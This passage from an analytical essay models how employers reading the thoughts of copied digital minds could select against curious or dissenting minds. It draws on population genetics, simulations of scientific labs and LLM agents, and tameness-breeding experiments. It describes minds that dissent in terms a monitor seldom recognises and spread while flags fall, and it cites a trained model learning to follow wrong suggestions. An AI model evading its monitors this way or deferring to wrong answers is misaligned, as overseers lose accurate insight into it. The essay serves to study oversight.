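| 1 and 2 | 0.010 | 460 | 1.0% |
| 1 and 5 | 0.039 | 115 | 4.1% |
| 10 and 50 | 0.33 | 12 | 49% |

Near the break-even point, small differences in productivity decide the outcome. In the main example, curious minds that are 2 percent more productive still fall to 1 percent of the population, after about 228 generations. If they are 6 percent more productive, plain minds fall to 1 percent instead, after about 252 generations. Hanson and Caplan's disagreement over whether lively minds are productive enough to be worth keeping therefore matters a great deal here, and the answer needs to be accurate to within a few percent.

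The condition also requires the employer to notice the extra output and reward it. An employer who can't measure a 4 percent difference between claims-checkers, but can easily see which ones drew a flag, will copy plain minds even when curious ones are worth more. The same happens when competitors share the benefit, as when a curious mind finds a flaw in the firm's methods and every competitor corrects it too.

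### When one flag bars a whole lineage

An overseer might reason that copies of one mind share its faults, and bar the entire lineage when any member is flagged. Larger lineages are then more likely to be barred. A lineage of 1,000 plain copies has ten million inspected thoughts per generation and averages 10 flags, so its chance of getting none is e^(−10), or about 1 in 22,000. A curious lineage of the same size averages 50 flags and has practically no chance of avoiding them all. To have an even chance of getting no flags, a lineage of 1,000 would need a flag rate of about one in 14 million, one-fourteenth of the plain minds' rate.

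Small lineages would do much better. A lineage of ten plain copies would survive a generation 90 percent of the time, and a lineage of ten curious copies 61 percent of the time. The rule would thus work against the very large clans that Hanson expects, until a lineage appeared that was almost never flagged.

An employer who followed this rule would soon have nobody left to copy, and would probably start to tolerate a few flags per lineage. That could make things worse for curious minds. Suppose the overseer bars a lineage of 1,000 only when it draws more than 20 flags in a generation. About 1 plain lineage in 630 would exceed the limit by bad luck, but only about 1 curious lineage in 800,000 would stay within it, so curious minds would almost disappear in a single round. When the overseer judges minds one at a time, most curious minds escape by luck, because 95 percent of them draw no flag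 in a given generation. The total for a lineage covers ten million thoughts, enough for luck to even out, so it is a good guide to the lineage's type.

### New curious minds

Some plain minds would presumably become curious, either from something they read or because an owner altered them. Harmful mutations likewise keep arising while selection removes them. Felsenstein shows that the harmful type's share settles at the mutation rate divided by the selection coefficient, s. If a fraction m of new plain minds turn curious in each generation, the share of curious minds therefore settles at m/s. If one in a thousand turns curious, that share is about 2.6 percent.

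He also explains the formula intuitively. Selection removes a fraction s of the rare type in each generation, so a rare line lasts 1/s generations on average, or about 25 here. The population therefore contains about 25 generations' worth of newcomers at any time. To keep half the population curious, about 2 percent of new plain minds would have to turn curious every generation. If m were larger than s, the curious minds would take over despite selection.

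Most curious minds in such a population would be recent converts. After 100 generations, a curious mind whose copies stay curious has about 2 percent as many descendants as a plain one. Among minds that inherit memories, a school of dissenting thought might need many generations of accumulated argument to mature, so a population could always contain dissenters but seldom have an old tradition of dissent. An employer could change that by restarting curious minds from old saved states or reserving copying places for them.

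### An advantage in being rare

Curious minds may also be more valuable when there are few of them. One of Felsenstein's natural examples is two types that eat different foods, so the rarer type has more to eat. In the insurance firm, the first mind to question refused claims might find many mistakes, but the hundredth would find few that the others had missed.

Suppose curious minds are 10 percent more productive when very rare, and this advantage shrinks steadily to nothing as they become universal. The flags cancel out an advantage of 4.1 percent, which is what curious minds have when they make up about 59 percent of the population. Below that share, their numbers grow faster than those of plain minds, and above it they grow more slowly, so their share returns to 59 percent. If flag rates were ten times higher, a 10 percent advantage would be far too small to keep curious minds from dying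 out.

The flags raise total output in this example. Without them, curious minds would outcompete plain ones until every mind was curious and the advantage disappeared. When 59 percent of its minds are curious, the population produces about 2.4 percent more than it would if all its minds were of one type. This result assumes that plain minds have no special strengths, but it shows that a larger share of curious minds doesn't always increase what a population gains from curiosity.

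Rarity could also lower the flag rate. Predators that hunt by sight often learn to look for the prey they have eaten lately and pass over unfamiliar kinds. A monitor trained on recently flagged thoughts might miss a new kind of dissent in the same way. But Felsenstein doubts that many traits can benefit from rarity at once, because they tend to depend on the same limited resource. Dissenting copies at a firm would likewise depend on a limited number of overlooked mistakes to find.

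The effect reverses if the monitor flags whatever is statistically unusual. Rare types are then copied less than common ones, so any balance between them is unstable. If the two types copied equally well when each made up half the population, a population that started with 51 percent curious minds would end up entirely curious, and one that started with 49 percent would end up with none. This kind of oversight would make minds alike, but not necessarily orthodox.

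### Losing variety by chance

Variety would shrink even if nobody read any thoughts. In every generation, some lineages would leave no copies through bad luck, and they could not return unless their states had been saved. Biologists call this kind of random change "drift".

In the standard model of drift, each new mind is a copy of a parent drawn at random from the N minds of the previous generation, so any two new minds have a 1/N chance of sharing a parent. A simple measure of diversity is the chance that two minds trace back to different founders. This chance therefore falls by a fraction 1/N each generation, to (1 − 1/N)^t after t generations. With 1,000 effective lineages, meaning as much drift as in an ideal population of 1,000, half of this diversity is gone after about 693 generations.

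Drift at that rate is slow compared with the effect of the flags in the main example. It would remove about 11 percent of the diversity over the 115 generations in which the flags reduce curious minds from half the population to 1 percent. Drift also favours neither type. As Felsenstein shows, a type's chance of taking over by drift alone equals its starting share, so out of many unmonitored societies that began half curious, about half would eventually become entirely curious.

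Chance matters much more when an employer copies only a few minds. If each generation is copied from only ten minds, drift halves the diversity in under seven generations, and a penalty of 4 percent hardly influences which type survives. A standard approximation predicts that plain minds would take over in about 60 percent of such societies and curious minds in the other 40 percent. Shulman's operators copy only a few top performers, so chance would have this strong effect whether or not they read thoughts.

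### Telling selection from inherited caution

Selection and inherited self-censorship both reduce the number of flags, but an equation that George Price published in 1970 can separate their effects. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, writes the change in a population's average trait as the sum of a selection term and a transmission term:

change in average z = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

Here z is the amount of the trait a mind has, w is the number of copies it leaves relative to the average, and Δz is the difference in z between its copies and itself. The selection term, Cov(w, z), is the covariance between copying and the trait, which is negative if minds with more of the trait tend to leave fewer copies. The transmission term, E(w Δz), is the average of Δz weighted by how much each mind is copied.

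Let z be the number of flags a mind draws per million thoughts. A population half plain and half curious has an average z of 3. In the main example, the selection term for the first generation is −0.040. If curious minds also learn a little caution at work and their copies inherit it, so that the copies draw 4.9 flags per million instead of 5, the transmission term is 0.5 × 0.98 × (−0.1), or −0.049. This 2 percent drop in the curious minds' flag rate lowers the average by more than selection does.

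Selection also weakens as curious minds become rarer. Gardner shows that the selection term is the trait's variance multiplied by the slope of the best-fit line relating copying to the trait. By the time curious minds are down to 1 percent, the variance is about a twenty-fifth of its starting value, and the selection term has shrunk with it. Learned caution doesn't fade like this if plain minds learn it too. Over a long period, inherited self-censorship could therefore reduce flags more than selection does, even where selection did more at first.

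*Studying Language Change Using Price Equation and Pólya-urn Dynamics* notes that the Price equation covers any mode of transmission, including learning and culture. It therefore suits minds that inherit memories. Applying it would require a record of which mind each copy came from and what both were like. An employer of digital minds could easily keep such a record, which biologists rarely have in full.

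Gardner stresses that the equation follows from definitions and predicts nothing without added assumptions about how copying and the trait are related. The split between the terms also depends on when the trait is measured. If a mind learns caution on Tuesday and so draws no flag by Friday, it would count as curious in a census taken on Monday and cautious in one taken on Friday. If all copies come from Monday's snapshot, the caution adds nothing to the transmission term.

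Selection can be further divided into selection between lineages and selection within them. Selection within a lineage is zero if all its members have the same flag rate, because flagged copies then differ from the others only by luck. Once copies have learned different things, selection can also act within a lineage, unless a lineage-wide bar gives all members the same outcome.

### Flags and the thoughts behind them

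Selection can change traits that nobody meant to reward or punish. In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) derived Price's equation for reinforcement learning, which trains a language model by making its rewarded answers more likely. The population in their equation consists of possible answers, not minds. They trained a small model on multiple-choice arithmetic questions that came with a suggested answer, and rewarded it only for being correct. When at least half of the suggestions in training were right, the model followed almost every wrong suggestion in later tests. Deference itself was never rewarded, but in training it often coincided with the right answer. The equation's selection term, added up over the training run, closely matched the measured rise in deference.

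Soubki and colleagues call such a trait a hitchhiker. In a simpler test with 512 prompts and 16 possible responses to each, a trait rose when it was positively correlated with good responses and fell when the correlation was negative, although the reward was the same in every case. A trait that no response displayed could not change.

Hitchhiking should be strong among minds that employers copy whole. The textbook Evolution's *Chapter 23 Answers* explains that without recombination, the shuffling of genes between parents, a strongly favoured variant can carry harmful ones with it until the entire population has them. If the insurance firm's plain minds also happened to be poor at statistics, the penalty for flags would make its workforce worse at statistics, unless its engineers could combine one mind's caution with another's skill.

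The approved opinions might themselves be hitchhikers, spreading only because the minds that hold them draw no flags. The philosopher Elliott Sober illustrates the problem with a sorting toy. In one version, a filter with round holes receives round red marbles and square marbles of other colours. Only red marbles pass, but they pass because they are round, so a round green marble would have passed too. Similarly, thought oversight lets through minds that draw no flags. If the only such minds hold approved opinions, those opinions will spread, but a dissenter whose thoughts drew no flags would get through just as easily.

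Farmers have seen this happen with weeds. *Population Genomic Approaches for Weed Science* reports that hand weeding selected for barnyard grass that looks like rice, because weeders left the plants they mistook for the crop. In India, farmers began growing purple-leaved rice so that they could spot green wild rice and pull it up. The wild rice acquired the purple-leaf gene by crossing with the crop, but remained a weed. According to *Interspecific Hybridization Is an Important Driving Force for Origin and Diversification*, the gene had spread so widely among the weeds within about 20 years that farmers could no longer rely on leaf colour to identify them.

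Suppose the flag model includes such minds, which dissent in terms the monitor seldom recognises and draw only half a flag per million thoughts. If they start as one mind in a thousand, then once the openly curious minds have gone, their numbers grow by about 0.5 percent per generation relative to the plain ones. They would need about 1,380 generations to reach half the population, or about 138 if flag rates were ten times higher. The overseer would see flags fall throughout, while the number of dissenters rose.

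### The weakest assumptions

The model assumes that a copy inherits its predecessor's flag rate in full. If only a quarter of the difference between plain and curious minds is heritable, the fall to 1 percent takes about 460 generations instead of 115.

No data support the assumption that curiosity raises the flag rate fivefold. A curious mind might learn the monitor's limits and stay within them more reliably than a plain one. Some monitors might mainly flag brooding on a single grievance, which could be more common in minds with few other interests. In either case, curious minds could draw fewer flags than plain ones, and oversight would select for curiosity.

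The model also keeps the rules fixed. Suppose instead that they count against curious minds in 60 percent of generations and against plain minds, by the same amount, in the other 40 percent. The effects partly cancel out, and the share of curious minds takes about 575 generations on average to fall to 1 percent. With an even split, selection would favor neither kind in the long run, though drift would still remove variety.

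Selection could also lead an overseer to change the rules. In the main example, the expected number of flags per mind is 0.03 per generation at the start and only about 0.01 once curious minds are rare. An overseer might take the lower count as proof that the monitoring had worked, and leave the rules alone. But one who suspected that the monitor had become less sensitive might add more thoughts to the forbidden list. Some of the minds that had counted as plain would then draw more flags than the rest, and selection would begin again among them.

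## Simulations of selection for caution and conformity

The flag model gives each type of mind a fixed copying rate. In most populations, an individual's success also depends on luck, its rivals and what the others believe. The equations then quickly become hard to solve, so researchers often simulate the process. They write a program that lets simple agents of several types earn payoffs, copies the successful ones and tracks how the mix of types changes. Because chance affects every run, they repeat the simulation many times and count how often each type wins.

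The agents in the simulations described here represent laboratories, investors and people who use AI. The simulations are relevant because successful agents spread their traits, as successful digital minds would, but none of them includes an overseer who reads thoughts.

### Laboratories that found laboratories

Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The natural selection of bad science*, built a framework that several later simulations share. It has 100 laboratories and alternates between two stages. In the science stage, labs test hypotheses and earn payoffs for publishing, and careful labs take longer to finish. In the evolution stage, the program draws ten labs at random and closes the oldest. It then draws another ten, and the one with the highest accumulated payoff founds a new lab, which inherits its methods with small random changes.

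Selection lowers standards in the simulation because careless labs publish more and so found more new labs. This happens even though no lab cheats, changes its methods to earn more, or censors itself.

Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues (2023), in *Replication of the natural selection of bad science*, tested whether the result depended on a programming mistake. The programmer rebuilt the model from its written description before looking at the original code, and four of the five sets of results matched. The fifth differed because the original program always used the starting value of 1 percent for a lab's tendency to repeat earlier studies, instead of the value the lab had inherited. In the corrected version, the average tendency climbed to nearly 100 percent before falling again, whereas in the original it rose slowly to about 8 percent. Careful work still declined, and Smaldino and McElreath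 (2023) kept their conclusions in *Correction to: 'The natural selection of bad science'*.

A simulation that survives this kind of check shows that its assumptions can produce a given outcome. By changing one setting at a time, researchers can also find out which assumption decides the outcome. They can't find out how likely the outcome is in a real population, because they chose the settings themselves. If a type wins 900 runs out of 1,000, that doesn't mean it has a 90 percent chance of winning outside the program. Measurements of real populations could help make the settings more realistic, but *The Cultural Evolution of Science* (Wu, O'Connor and Smaldino, 2022), a review of such models, reports that they have led to relatively little new empirical work.

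### Cautious and risky science

In *The Natural Selection of Conservative Science*, O'Connor (2019) adapted the framework to ask whether selection could make science more cautious. Each of her 100 labs has an even chance of starting out conservative. A conservative lab's projects succeed with probability 0.8, and each success earns one unit of credit. The other labs take risks. They all succeed less often than conservative labs, but each success earns them more, between 2 and 20 units depending on the simulation.

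Each risky lab gets its own success rate at random, with low rates common and high ones rare. In the setting used for the results below, the highest possible rate is 0.18, and about a third of risky labs can never succeed.

Students of conservative labs inherit their adviser's success rate exactly. Students of risky labs also take risks, but they inherit the adviser's success rate only with probability t, and otherwise draw a new one. When t is 0, a brilliant adviser's students are no better than other risk-takers. O'Connor ran 1,000 simulations of 1,000 rounds for each combination of settings. Labs never switch between caution and risk, so a type that dies out can't return.

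Risk-takers did much better than expected from their average earnings. Even with t at 0, the two types won equally often when a risky success was worth only 10 units, although the average risky lab then earned about 0.5 per round, against 0.8 for a conservative lab. At nearly 16 units, where the two types earn the same on average, risk-takers won every simulation.

This happens because risky labs differ widely in expected earnings. When a success is worth 10 units, the best possible risky lab earns 1.8 per round on average, and about 29 percent of new risky labs have higher expected earnings than a conservative one. Only the top lab in each sample founds a new lab, so the many failures do the risky type little harm.

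Stronger competition further helps risk-takers. O'Connor varied the competition by changing how many labs the program compares when it chooses which one will found the next. With only one lab to choose from, success makes no difference, and 99 percent of simulations still contained both types at the end. As the program compares more labs, only the very highest earners found new ones, and these tend to be risk-takers.

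This result conflicts with the philosopher Kyle Stanford's suggestion that severe competition for academic jobs makes science more conservative. O'Connor points out that competition could push individual scientists towards safe projects while selection favours the lineages that take risks. The same could happen among digital minds, with each mind learning caution while employers copy the bold ones. She also warns that her model leaves out the pressure on young scientists to publish quickly to get a job, and that this pressure could favour dependable work.

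Inheritance can reverse the outcome. With a risky success worth 7 units and samples of ten labs, conservative labs usually won when t was low, and risk-takers won more often as t rose. A successful risk-taker can place many students, but if those students don't inherit the ability to succeed, the lineage soon loses its advantage. O'Connor notes that a student of an economist who models household bargaining can build such models too, while a student of Einstein may not be able to repeat his successes.

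O'Connor presents these results mainly as a "how-possibly" explanation, meaning that selection could make science conservative even if no scientist chose to play safe. She doesn't claim to have shown that this has happened.

### Copying a maverick

Applying these results to digital minds requires some inference. Unlike a student of Einstein, a copy of him would have his whole mind. If success depends on the mind, copying sets t to 1, and the best mavericks should spread more easily than they do among human scientists. The firms Hanson describes, which train many ems and copy only the best, would also create the fierce competition that favours risk-takers. O'Connor's results therefore suggest that, without oversight, copying could work against caution.

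But success may depend on something that copying can't reproduce. A mind can't make the same discovery twice, and though its fifty copies all know the answer, so does everyone who has read the published result. If the mind succeeded because it happened to choose the right problem, its copies have no better prospects than copies of a mind that chose the wrong one, so t is close to 0 however exact the copying.

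A single breakthrough is only weak evidence of ability, so an employer would find it hard to tell ability from luck. In O'Connor's setting, risky labs succeed about 5 percent of the time on average, while those that succeed in their first round have an average success rate of about 11 percent.

Flags could also remove mavericks before they succeed. A mind with the best risky success rate, 18 percent per round, takes between five and six rounds on average to achieve its first success. If it draws flags as often as a curious mind in the flag model, and a single flag ends its line, it has a 78 percent chance of succeeding before its first flag. That chance falls to 22 percent if flag rates are ten times higher. For a conservative mind with a plain mind's flag rate, the chances are 99 and 88 percent. These calculations assume that minds that take risks in their work also have more thoughts that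 draw flags. This may be false, since a physicist can gamble on a strange theory without ever doubting her employer.

Imperfect monitoring lets some mavericks escape punishment. In a simulation, Smaldino and McElreath tried to preserve careful science by penalizing labs whose findings failed to replicate. The penalty for each failure was 100 times what the lab had gained from the finding. Care still fell to its minimum, even when half of all studies were replications. The penalty could give careless labs a lower average payoff than careful ones, but a few careless labs escaped it by luck and had the highest payoffs of all.

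Flagged minds could be in a similar position. The break-even condition in the flag model depends on each type's average output, because it assumes that employers make copies in proportion to output. Averages don't matter to an employer who copies only the best mind. If curious minds produce some of the best work and most of them avoid a flag in any one round, the best unflagged mind will often be curious. More thorough inspection would make this less likely because fewer curious minds would avoid a flag, but a harsher penalty would have no effect because the employer has already ruled out the flagged minds.

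### Favouring the familiar

In O'Connor's simulation, labs succeed or fail by the credit they earn, regardless of what their rivals think of their ideas. Akerlof and Michaillat (2017), in *Beetles*, use equations instead of a simulation to examine what happens when evaluators favour people who think as they do. The title refers to experiments in which Chicago entomologists put two species of flour beetle into jars with ample food and space, expecting the fitter species to win. One species always died out, but which one varied. The beetles eat eggs, and they eat the other species' eggs more readily than their own, so a species that gained a lead tended to extend it.

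In the model, each tenured scientist believes in either an old paradigm or a new and better one, and trains students who share that belief. A randomly chosen tenured scientist then decides whether each student gets tenure. Students of the new paradigm tend to do better research, so unbiased evaluators would give them tenure more often. J is the difference between the two groups' chances. Biased evaluators raise the chances of candidates who share their paradigm by ε and lower the others' chances by the same amount.

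If ε is no more than half of J, the better paradigm always wins in the end, however few scientists believe in it at first. If the bias is larger, the better paradigm wins only if its share of tenured scientists starts above a threshold:

σ* = ½(1 − J/2ε)

Suppose unbiased evaluators would give tenure to 60 percent of new-paradigm candidates and 50 percent of old-paradigm ones, so J is 0.1. With a bias of 5 percentage points, the new paradigm always wins. With a bias of 10 points, it wins only if it starts with more than 25 percent of tenured scientists, and with a bias of 20 points, more than 37.5 percent. If neither paradigm is better, any bias lets the initial majority take over.

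Overseers of digital minds would resemble these evaluators if they were drawn from the minds they oversee, or if engineers kept retraining the monitoring software on whatever most minds currently think. The flag model has a similar tipping point when a monitor flags anything unusual. Akerlof and Michaillat add that a better way of thinking can lose to a worse one because it starts out rare, as most new ideas do. A fixed list of forbidden thoughts has no such tipping point, because it penalises the same thoughts however many minds have them.

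The risk is greatest where evaluators have trouble telling good work from bad, which makes J small. Better evidence can help a minority view survive. Akerlof and Michaillat give the example of Galileo's telescopes, which made it much harder to explain away observations that didn't fit the old astronomy. In their model, a new paradigm with a 10 percent share and a bias of 10 points against it starts to grow once J exceeds 0.16. Outside evaluators may help too. Wu and colleagues describe later simulations in which better methods spread more easily when scientists from neighbouring fields assessed the work.

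Conformity can also spread without any favouritism, if it makes agents more accurate. Innocenti and Rozzi (2026), in *An Evolutionary Analysis of Narrative Selection*, simulate 500 agents, who could be investors judging a firm. In each period the firm does well with probability q, and every agent receives a piece of news that is right 75 percent of the time. Standard agents know this figure, while the other four types treat each item as either 60 or 90 percent reliable. Overconfident agents trust news that supports their existing beliefs, and underconfident agents trust news that contradicts them. Conformists choose the figure that brings their belief closest to the population's average, and anti-conformists choose the one that takes it furthest away.

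Every ten periods, the program removes some agents and replaces them with new agents of random types. Agents whose beliefs are further from q are more likely to be removed. For values of q from 0.5 to 0.9, conformists ended up as 38 to 43 percent of the population, and each of the other types as 8 to 25 percent.

Conformists did well because all the agents mistakenly treat the news as evidence about a single fixed fact, when the firm's performance changes from one period to the next. Standard agents therefore become almost certain that the firm will do well, even if the true probability is only 70 percent. Conformists stay close to the average belief, which remains nearer the truth partly because the program removes inaccurate agents and partly because new ones start with moderate beliefs.

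Conformists have an advantage over standard agents only when survival depends on accuracy, the outcome is uncertain, and selection keeps the average belief near the truth. When the firm is sure to do well, complete confidence is correct and standard agents have the advantage. The conformists' lead narrows if the two readings of the news are more alike, or if the news is more reliable and the outcome fairly predictable.

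Thought oversight could remove the condition that keeps the average belief close to the truth. If an overseer removed minds for straying from an official doctrine, the average belief would move towards that doctrine. Minds that followed the average would then survive even where the doctrine was false. The simulated conformists also differ from minds that avoid forbidden thoughts, because they use their own evidence and the crowd affects only how much they trust that evidence.

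The new agents' random types help keep the population mixed. If the program had replaced the removed agents with copies of the survivors, conformists might have taken over. That could have made conformity less successful because, as Innocenti and Rozzi point out, the average is a useful guide only while the population remains varied.

### What happens to variety

Two more simulations track variety more directly. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) simulates 512 people who each use an AI assistant. Each user chooses one of three language models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite or GPT-5.4 Mini) and tells it to act either for the good of the group or for the user alone. The models wrote their strategies in advance, as short computer programs.

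The assistants play three games in which selfishness benefits the individual but can harm the group. In the public goods game, players pay into a fund that grows and is then shared equally. In the collective risk game, disaster strikes unless at least half of the players contribute. In the common resource game, players harvest a resource that grows back only if they leave enough of it.

After each round of games, every user compares payoffs with another user chosen at random and may switch to that user's model and instruction. The chance of switching is 50 percent if the two earned the same, and about 73 percent if the other user earned the maximum possible and the first earned the minimum. A user who switches gets a different strategy of the same type as the other user's, so a type can spread without any program being copied exactly. The researchers ran 100 simulations of 2,000 generations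 for each game and group size.

| Game | Players in each group | Users choosing the good of the group | Welfare, from 0 (worst possible) to 100 (best) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 4 | 40% | 65 |
| Public goods | 64 | 11% | 4 |
| Collective risk | 4 | 18% | 57 |
| Collective risk | 64 | 9% | 23 |
| Common resource | 4 | 56% | 91 |
| Common resource | 64 | 19% | 15 |

Group size mattered most. Willis and colleagues suggest that small groups sometimes consist entirely of cooperative assistants and do so well that other users copy them. This seldom happens in groups of 64, where selfish assistants usually have others to exploit. The strength of selection affected the numbers, but larger groups still had a greater risk of a poor outcome. The researchers call their analysis structural, meaning that it identifies where such a population tends to end up but doesn't predict how soon a real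 one would get there.

The populations kept some variety, partly because users occasionally changed model or instruction at random. In groups of 64, selfish users of GPT-5.4 Mini made up 80 percent of the population in the collective risk game and 65 percent in the public goods game. In the common resource game, no combination of model and instruction made up more than 38 percent. In the public goods and common resource games, the cooperative strategies differed more from one another than the selfish ones did, so a shift towards selfishness would probably also narrow the range of behaviour. The study did not measure this in the final populations.

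Questioning an employer's methods can resemble cooperation in these games, because it takes the questioner's time and everyone at the firm benefits from the answer. When it does, a firm that ranked thousands of minds by individual output might lose its questioners even without reading any thoughts. A firm that copied whole teams based on their joint results might keep them.

In Willis and colleagues' simulation, users copy one another's tools. *The Digital Ecosystem of Beliefs* (Bossens, Feng and Ong, 2024) simulates agents who also change one another's opinions. In its main experiments, ten AIs and twenty humans post messages on a network modelled on YouTube. Each agent holds one of ten positions on an issue, numbered 0 to 9. An agent's way of choosing messages spreads if it attracts views, while beliefs spread through persuasion and carry over from one generation to the next.

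When the AIs had no advantages and agents' trust in one another varied at random, opinions stayed spread almost evenly across the ten positions. The researchers then made the AIs faster and more influential and had them all hold position 0. On average, 49 percent of humans adopted that position, compared with 5 percent when the AIs had no advantages. The figure was 72 percent when agents never changed whom they trusted, and up to 85 percent when each also believed only a few channels. Many positions at the opposite extreme disappeared. In a larger simulation with 300 agents, each agent had more sources to learn from, and opinions were much more evenly spread.

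Copied minds could be especially vulnerable to forming uniform opinions, because copies from one saved state begin by trusting the same sources. An employer who copies a mind that listens to very few others might then produce a uniform population without selecting for any particular opinion.

The simulation also measured how much agents' strategies for choosing messages differed. The average distance between strategies was about 0.1 within each of the three groups (one of AIs and two of humans) and 1.2 to 1.6 between groups. Some of this division is built in, because the program evolves each group separately. A society of large lineages would similarly have most of its variety between lineages, so it would lose much of that variety if an overseer barred a few of them.

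Bossens and colleagues caution that their agents may not behave like real users, and that the framework is for exploring plausible mechanisms. One of these mechanisms is a penalty for insincerity, which, like thought oversight, requires access to an agent's beliefs. The program compares each message with what its sender believes and lowers the sender's score if they differ. When agents placed more trust in high scorers, strengthening this penalty reduced the share of humans at position 0 from 38 to 30 percent. Agents can hold any position without being penalized, as long as their messages match their beliefs. An overseer who could read minds might therefore protect a range of opinions from propaganda by punishing deception but not dissent.

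## Breeding experiments that selected for tameness

In a simulation, two traits change together only if the program links them, but a breeder who selects animals for one trait may change others by accident, because one gene can affect several traits. To find out which others change, researchers can select for a single disposition over many generations, keep other lines for comparison, and measure traits they didn't select for. They have done this under controlled conditions only in breeding experiments, including one with silver foxes in Siberia and another with red junglefowl, the ancestors of chickens, in Sweden.

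Both teams selected for tameness, meaning low fear of people. Tameness resembles the docility that Caplan expects employers to favour in emulations, but it isn't the same as conformist thinking. A tame animal could be less curious than a fearful one, or more curious because it is less afraid.

### The Siberian foxes

The geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began the fox experiment in Novosibirsk in 1959 with 30 males and 100 females, most of them from a fur farm in Estonia. He suspected that selection for tameness alone had given domestic animals their floppy ears, patchy coats and other shared features. After he died in 1985, his colleague Lyudmila Trut continued the work. *Early Canid Domestication* (Trut, 1999) describes the experiment's first 40 years.

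An experimenter offered each pup food by hand and tried to stroke it every month from the age of one month until six or seven months. The team then sorted the foxes into three classes. Foxes in Class III fled or bit, those in Class II tolerated petting, and those in Class I wagged their tails and whined. By the sixth generation, some foxes were so eager for human contact that the team added a higher class, the "domesticated elite". The team usually let no more than 4 or 5 percent of males and about 20 percent of females breed. They didn't train the foxes, so that any change would come from selection rather than learning.

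Scientific American's *Wild Foxes Can Be Transformed into Pets in a Few Generations* puts the share of elite foxes at 2 percent in the sixth generation. Trut reports 18 percent in the tenth, 35 percent in the twentieth, and 70 to 80 percent after 30 to 35 generations. The team swapped newborns and embryos between mothers of different temperaments, and from the results estimated that genes accounted for about 35 percent of the variation in how defensively foxes reacted to people.

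The foxes are a poor guide to how fast a mild penalty would work, as a rough comparison with the flag model shows. Breeders predict the change per generation by multiplying a trait's heritability by the gap between the chosen parents' average and the population's. If tameness follows a bell curve, choosing the top 5 percent of males and 20 percent of females gives a gap of about 1.7 standard deviations. With a heritability of 35 percent, average tameness should rise by about 0.6 standard deviations per generation. In the flag model's main example, flags rule out about 3 percent of minds. Even if those were the most curious 3 percent, and copies inherited curiosity in full, average curiosity would fall by only 0.07 standard deviations per generation.

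The foxes also changed more slowly than the formula predicts. On the same bell curve, the rise in the elite share between the tenth and twentieth generations corresponds to a shift of about half a standard deviation, while the formula predicts six. Selection had probably reduced the heritable variation by then. The team also brought in foxes from commercial farms to limit inbreeding, which would have lowered the population's average tameness. Newly founded lineages could slow selection among digital minds in the same way.

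### Traits that nobody selected

In the eighth to tenth generations, some foxes lost pigment in patches of their coats. Floppy ears and curled tails came next, followed by shorter legs and tails after 15 to 20 generations. After 12 generations, the foxes' resting levels of corticosteroids, which help the body respond to stress, were slightly more than half those of a comparison group, and by 28 to 30 generations they had halved again. Tame pups began to fear unfamiliar things at nine weeks or later, rather than at six weeks.

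Belyaev proposed that genes affecting behaviour also regulate an animal's early development, so selection for tameness alters the timing of many other changes. If minds are built in a similar way, selection against forbidden thoughts could alter abilities that seem unrelated to those thoughts.

Lord, Larson and colleagues dispute this reading of the experiment in *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome* (2019). They traced the founding foxes to fur farms on Prince Edward Island in eastern Canada, where farmers had bred foxes since the 1880s and had deliberately selected for white markings. Some of those foxes had floppy ears, and photographs from 1922 show them being friendly to people. Belyaev's tame line did have more white patches than unselected foxes (12 percent against 1 percent) and more curled tails (9 percent against 1 percent). But both populations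 were small enough for chance alone to produce large genetic differences. The breeders could also see the traits they were looking for, which may have influenced their choices.

Lord and colleagues propose three tests for whether selection for tameness caused another trait. The trait should appear or spread when the selection begins, it should be more common in the selected population than in others, and the tamest animals in that population should be the most likely to have it. They found no domestic species in which any trait reported in the foxes passed all three tests.

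Wright and colleagues replied in *Defining the Domestication Syndrome* that the points about the foxes' origins were valid, but the tests were too strict and excluded features found in nearly all domestic animals. Lord and colleagues answered in *Brain size does not rescue domestication syndrome* that there was still too little data to show that a universal set of traits exists. A rival theory, in *Shared reproductive disruption, not neural crest or tameness, explains the domestication syndrome*, attributes the shared traits to disrupted reproduction.

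The dispute is mainly about the foxes' ears, coats and skulls, but Lord and colleagues accept that their behaviour changed and that the change is heritable. They think the behaviour changed quickly because some founders were already friendly. This fits Hanson's expectation that the values of a few early uploads would come to dominate. The educational article *Fear and Foxes* suggests that a separate line of aggressive foxes may show how quickly breeders can undo tameness.

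The three tests would also work for studying thought oversight. To attribute a loss of curiosity to flags, researchers would need to show that monitored minds were less curious than unmonitored ones, that curiosity declined once the flags began, and that the minds with the fewest flags were the least curious.

### Fearful and fearless junglefowl

The Swedish experiment has an advantage over the Siberian one because researchers can compare its birds with domestic chickens. *Heritability and Genetic Correlations of Fear-Related Behaviour in Red Junglefowl* (Agnvall, Jöngren et al., 2012) covers its first three generations. The team interbred birds from two zoo populations and tested each of their descendants at 12 weeks. A person slowly approached the bird in a small arena, then tried to touch it. The team bred one line from the most fearful birds and another from the least fearful.

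Agnvall and Jensen (2016), in *Effects of Divergent Selection for Fear of Humans on Behaviour*, tested whether five generations of selection had changed how birds explore. They put each bird in an arena with a box in every corner. Each box held a cup of ordinary food, a cup of wood shavings, and a cup of shavings with 20 mealworms hidden in them. Birds from the tame and fearful lines pecked in the mealworm cups, and moved between corners, about equally often. This was surprising because earlier work on the same population had found a strong genetic link between fear of humans and behaviour in this test. The researchers suggest that five generations may have been too few. The lines also shared pens, so the fearful birds may have made the tame ones more nervous.

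In other tests, tamer birds were more active. Katajamaa and Jensen (2020), in *Tameness correlates with domestication related traits in a Red Junglefowl intercross*, crossed the two lines after eight generations and bred their descendants together, which reshuffles the genes and breaks up many chance links between traits. Birds with little fear of humans still moved around more in an open arena.

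In *Selection for tameness alters play-like behaviour in red junglefowl*, Oscarsson, Gjøen and Jensen (2025) studied chicks after 13 and 14 generations of selection. They put small groups in a large enclosure with a perch, a hanging chain and a rubber worm. Tame chicks ran about and played with objects more than fearful ones did, but sparred with each other less.

The team also compared the birds' brains, since domestic animals often have smaller brains for their size than their wild relatives. Agnvall, Bélteky and Jensen (2017), in *Brain size is reduced by selection for tameness in Red Junglefowl*, found that after five generations the tame line had smaller brains than the fearful one. But the tame birds' brains weighed about the same as the original parents', and most of the difference came from brains getting larger in the fearful line. The study also cites an earlier finding that tame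 birds were bolder with an unfamiliar object.

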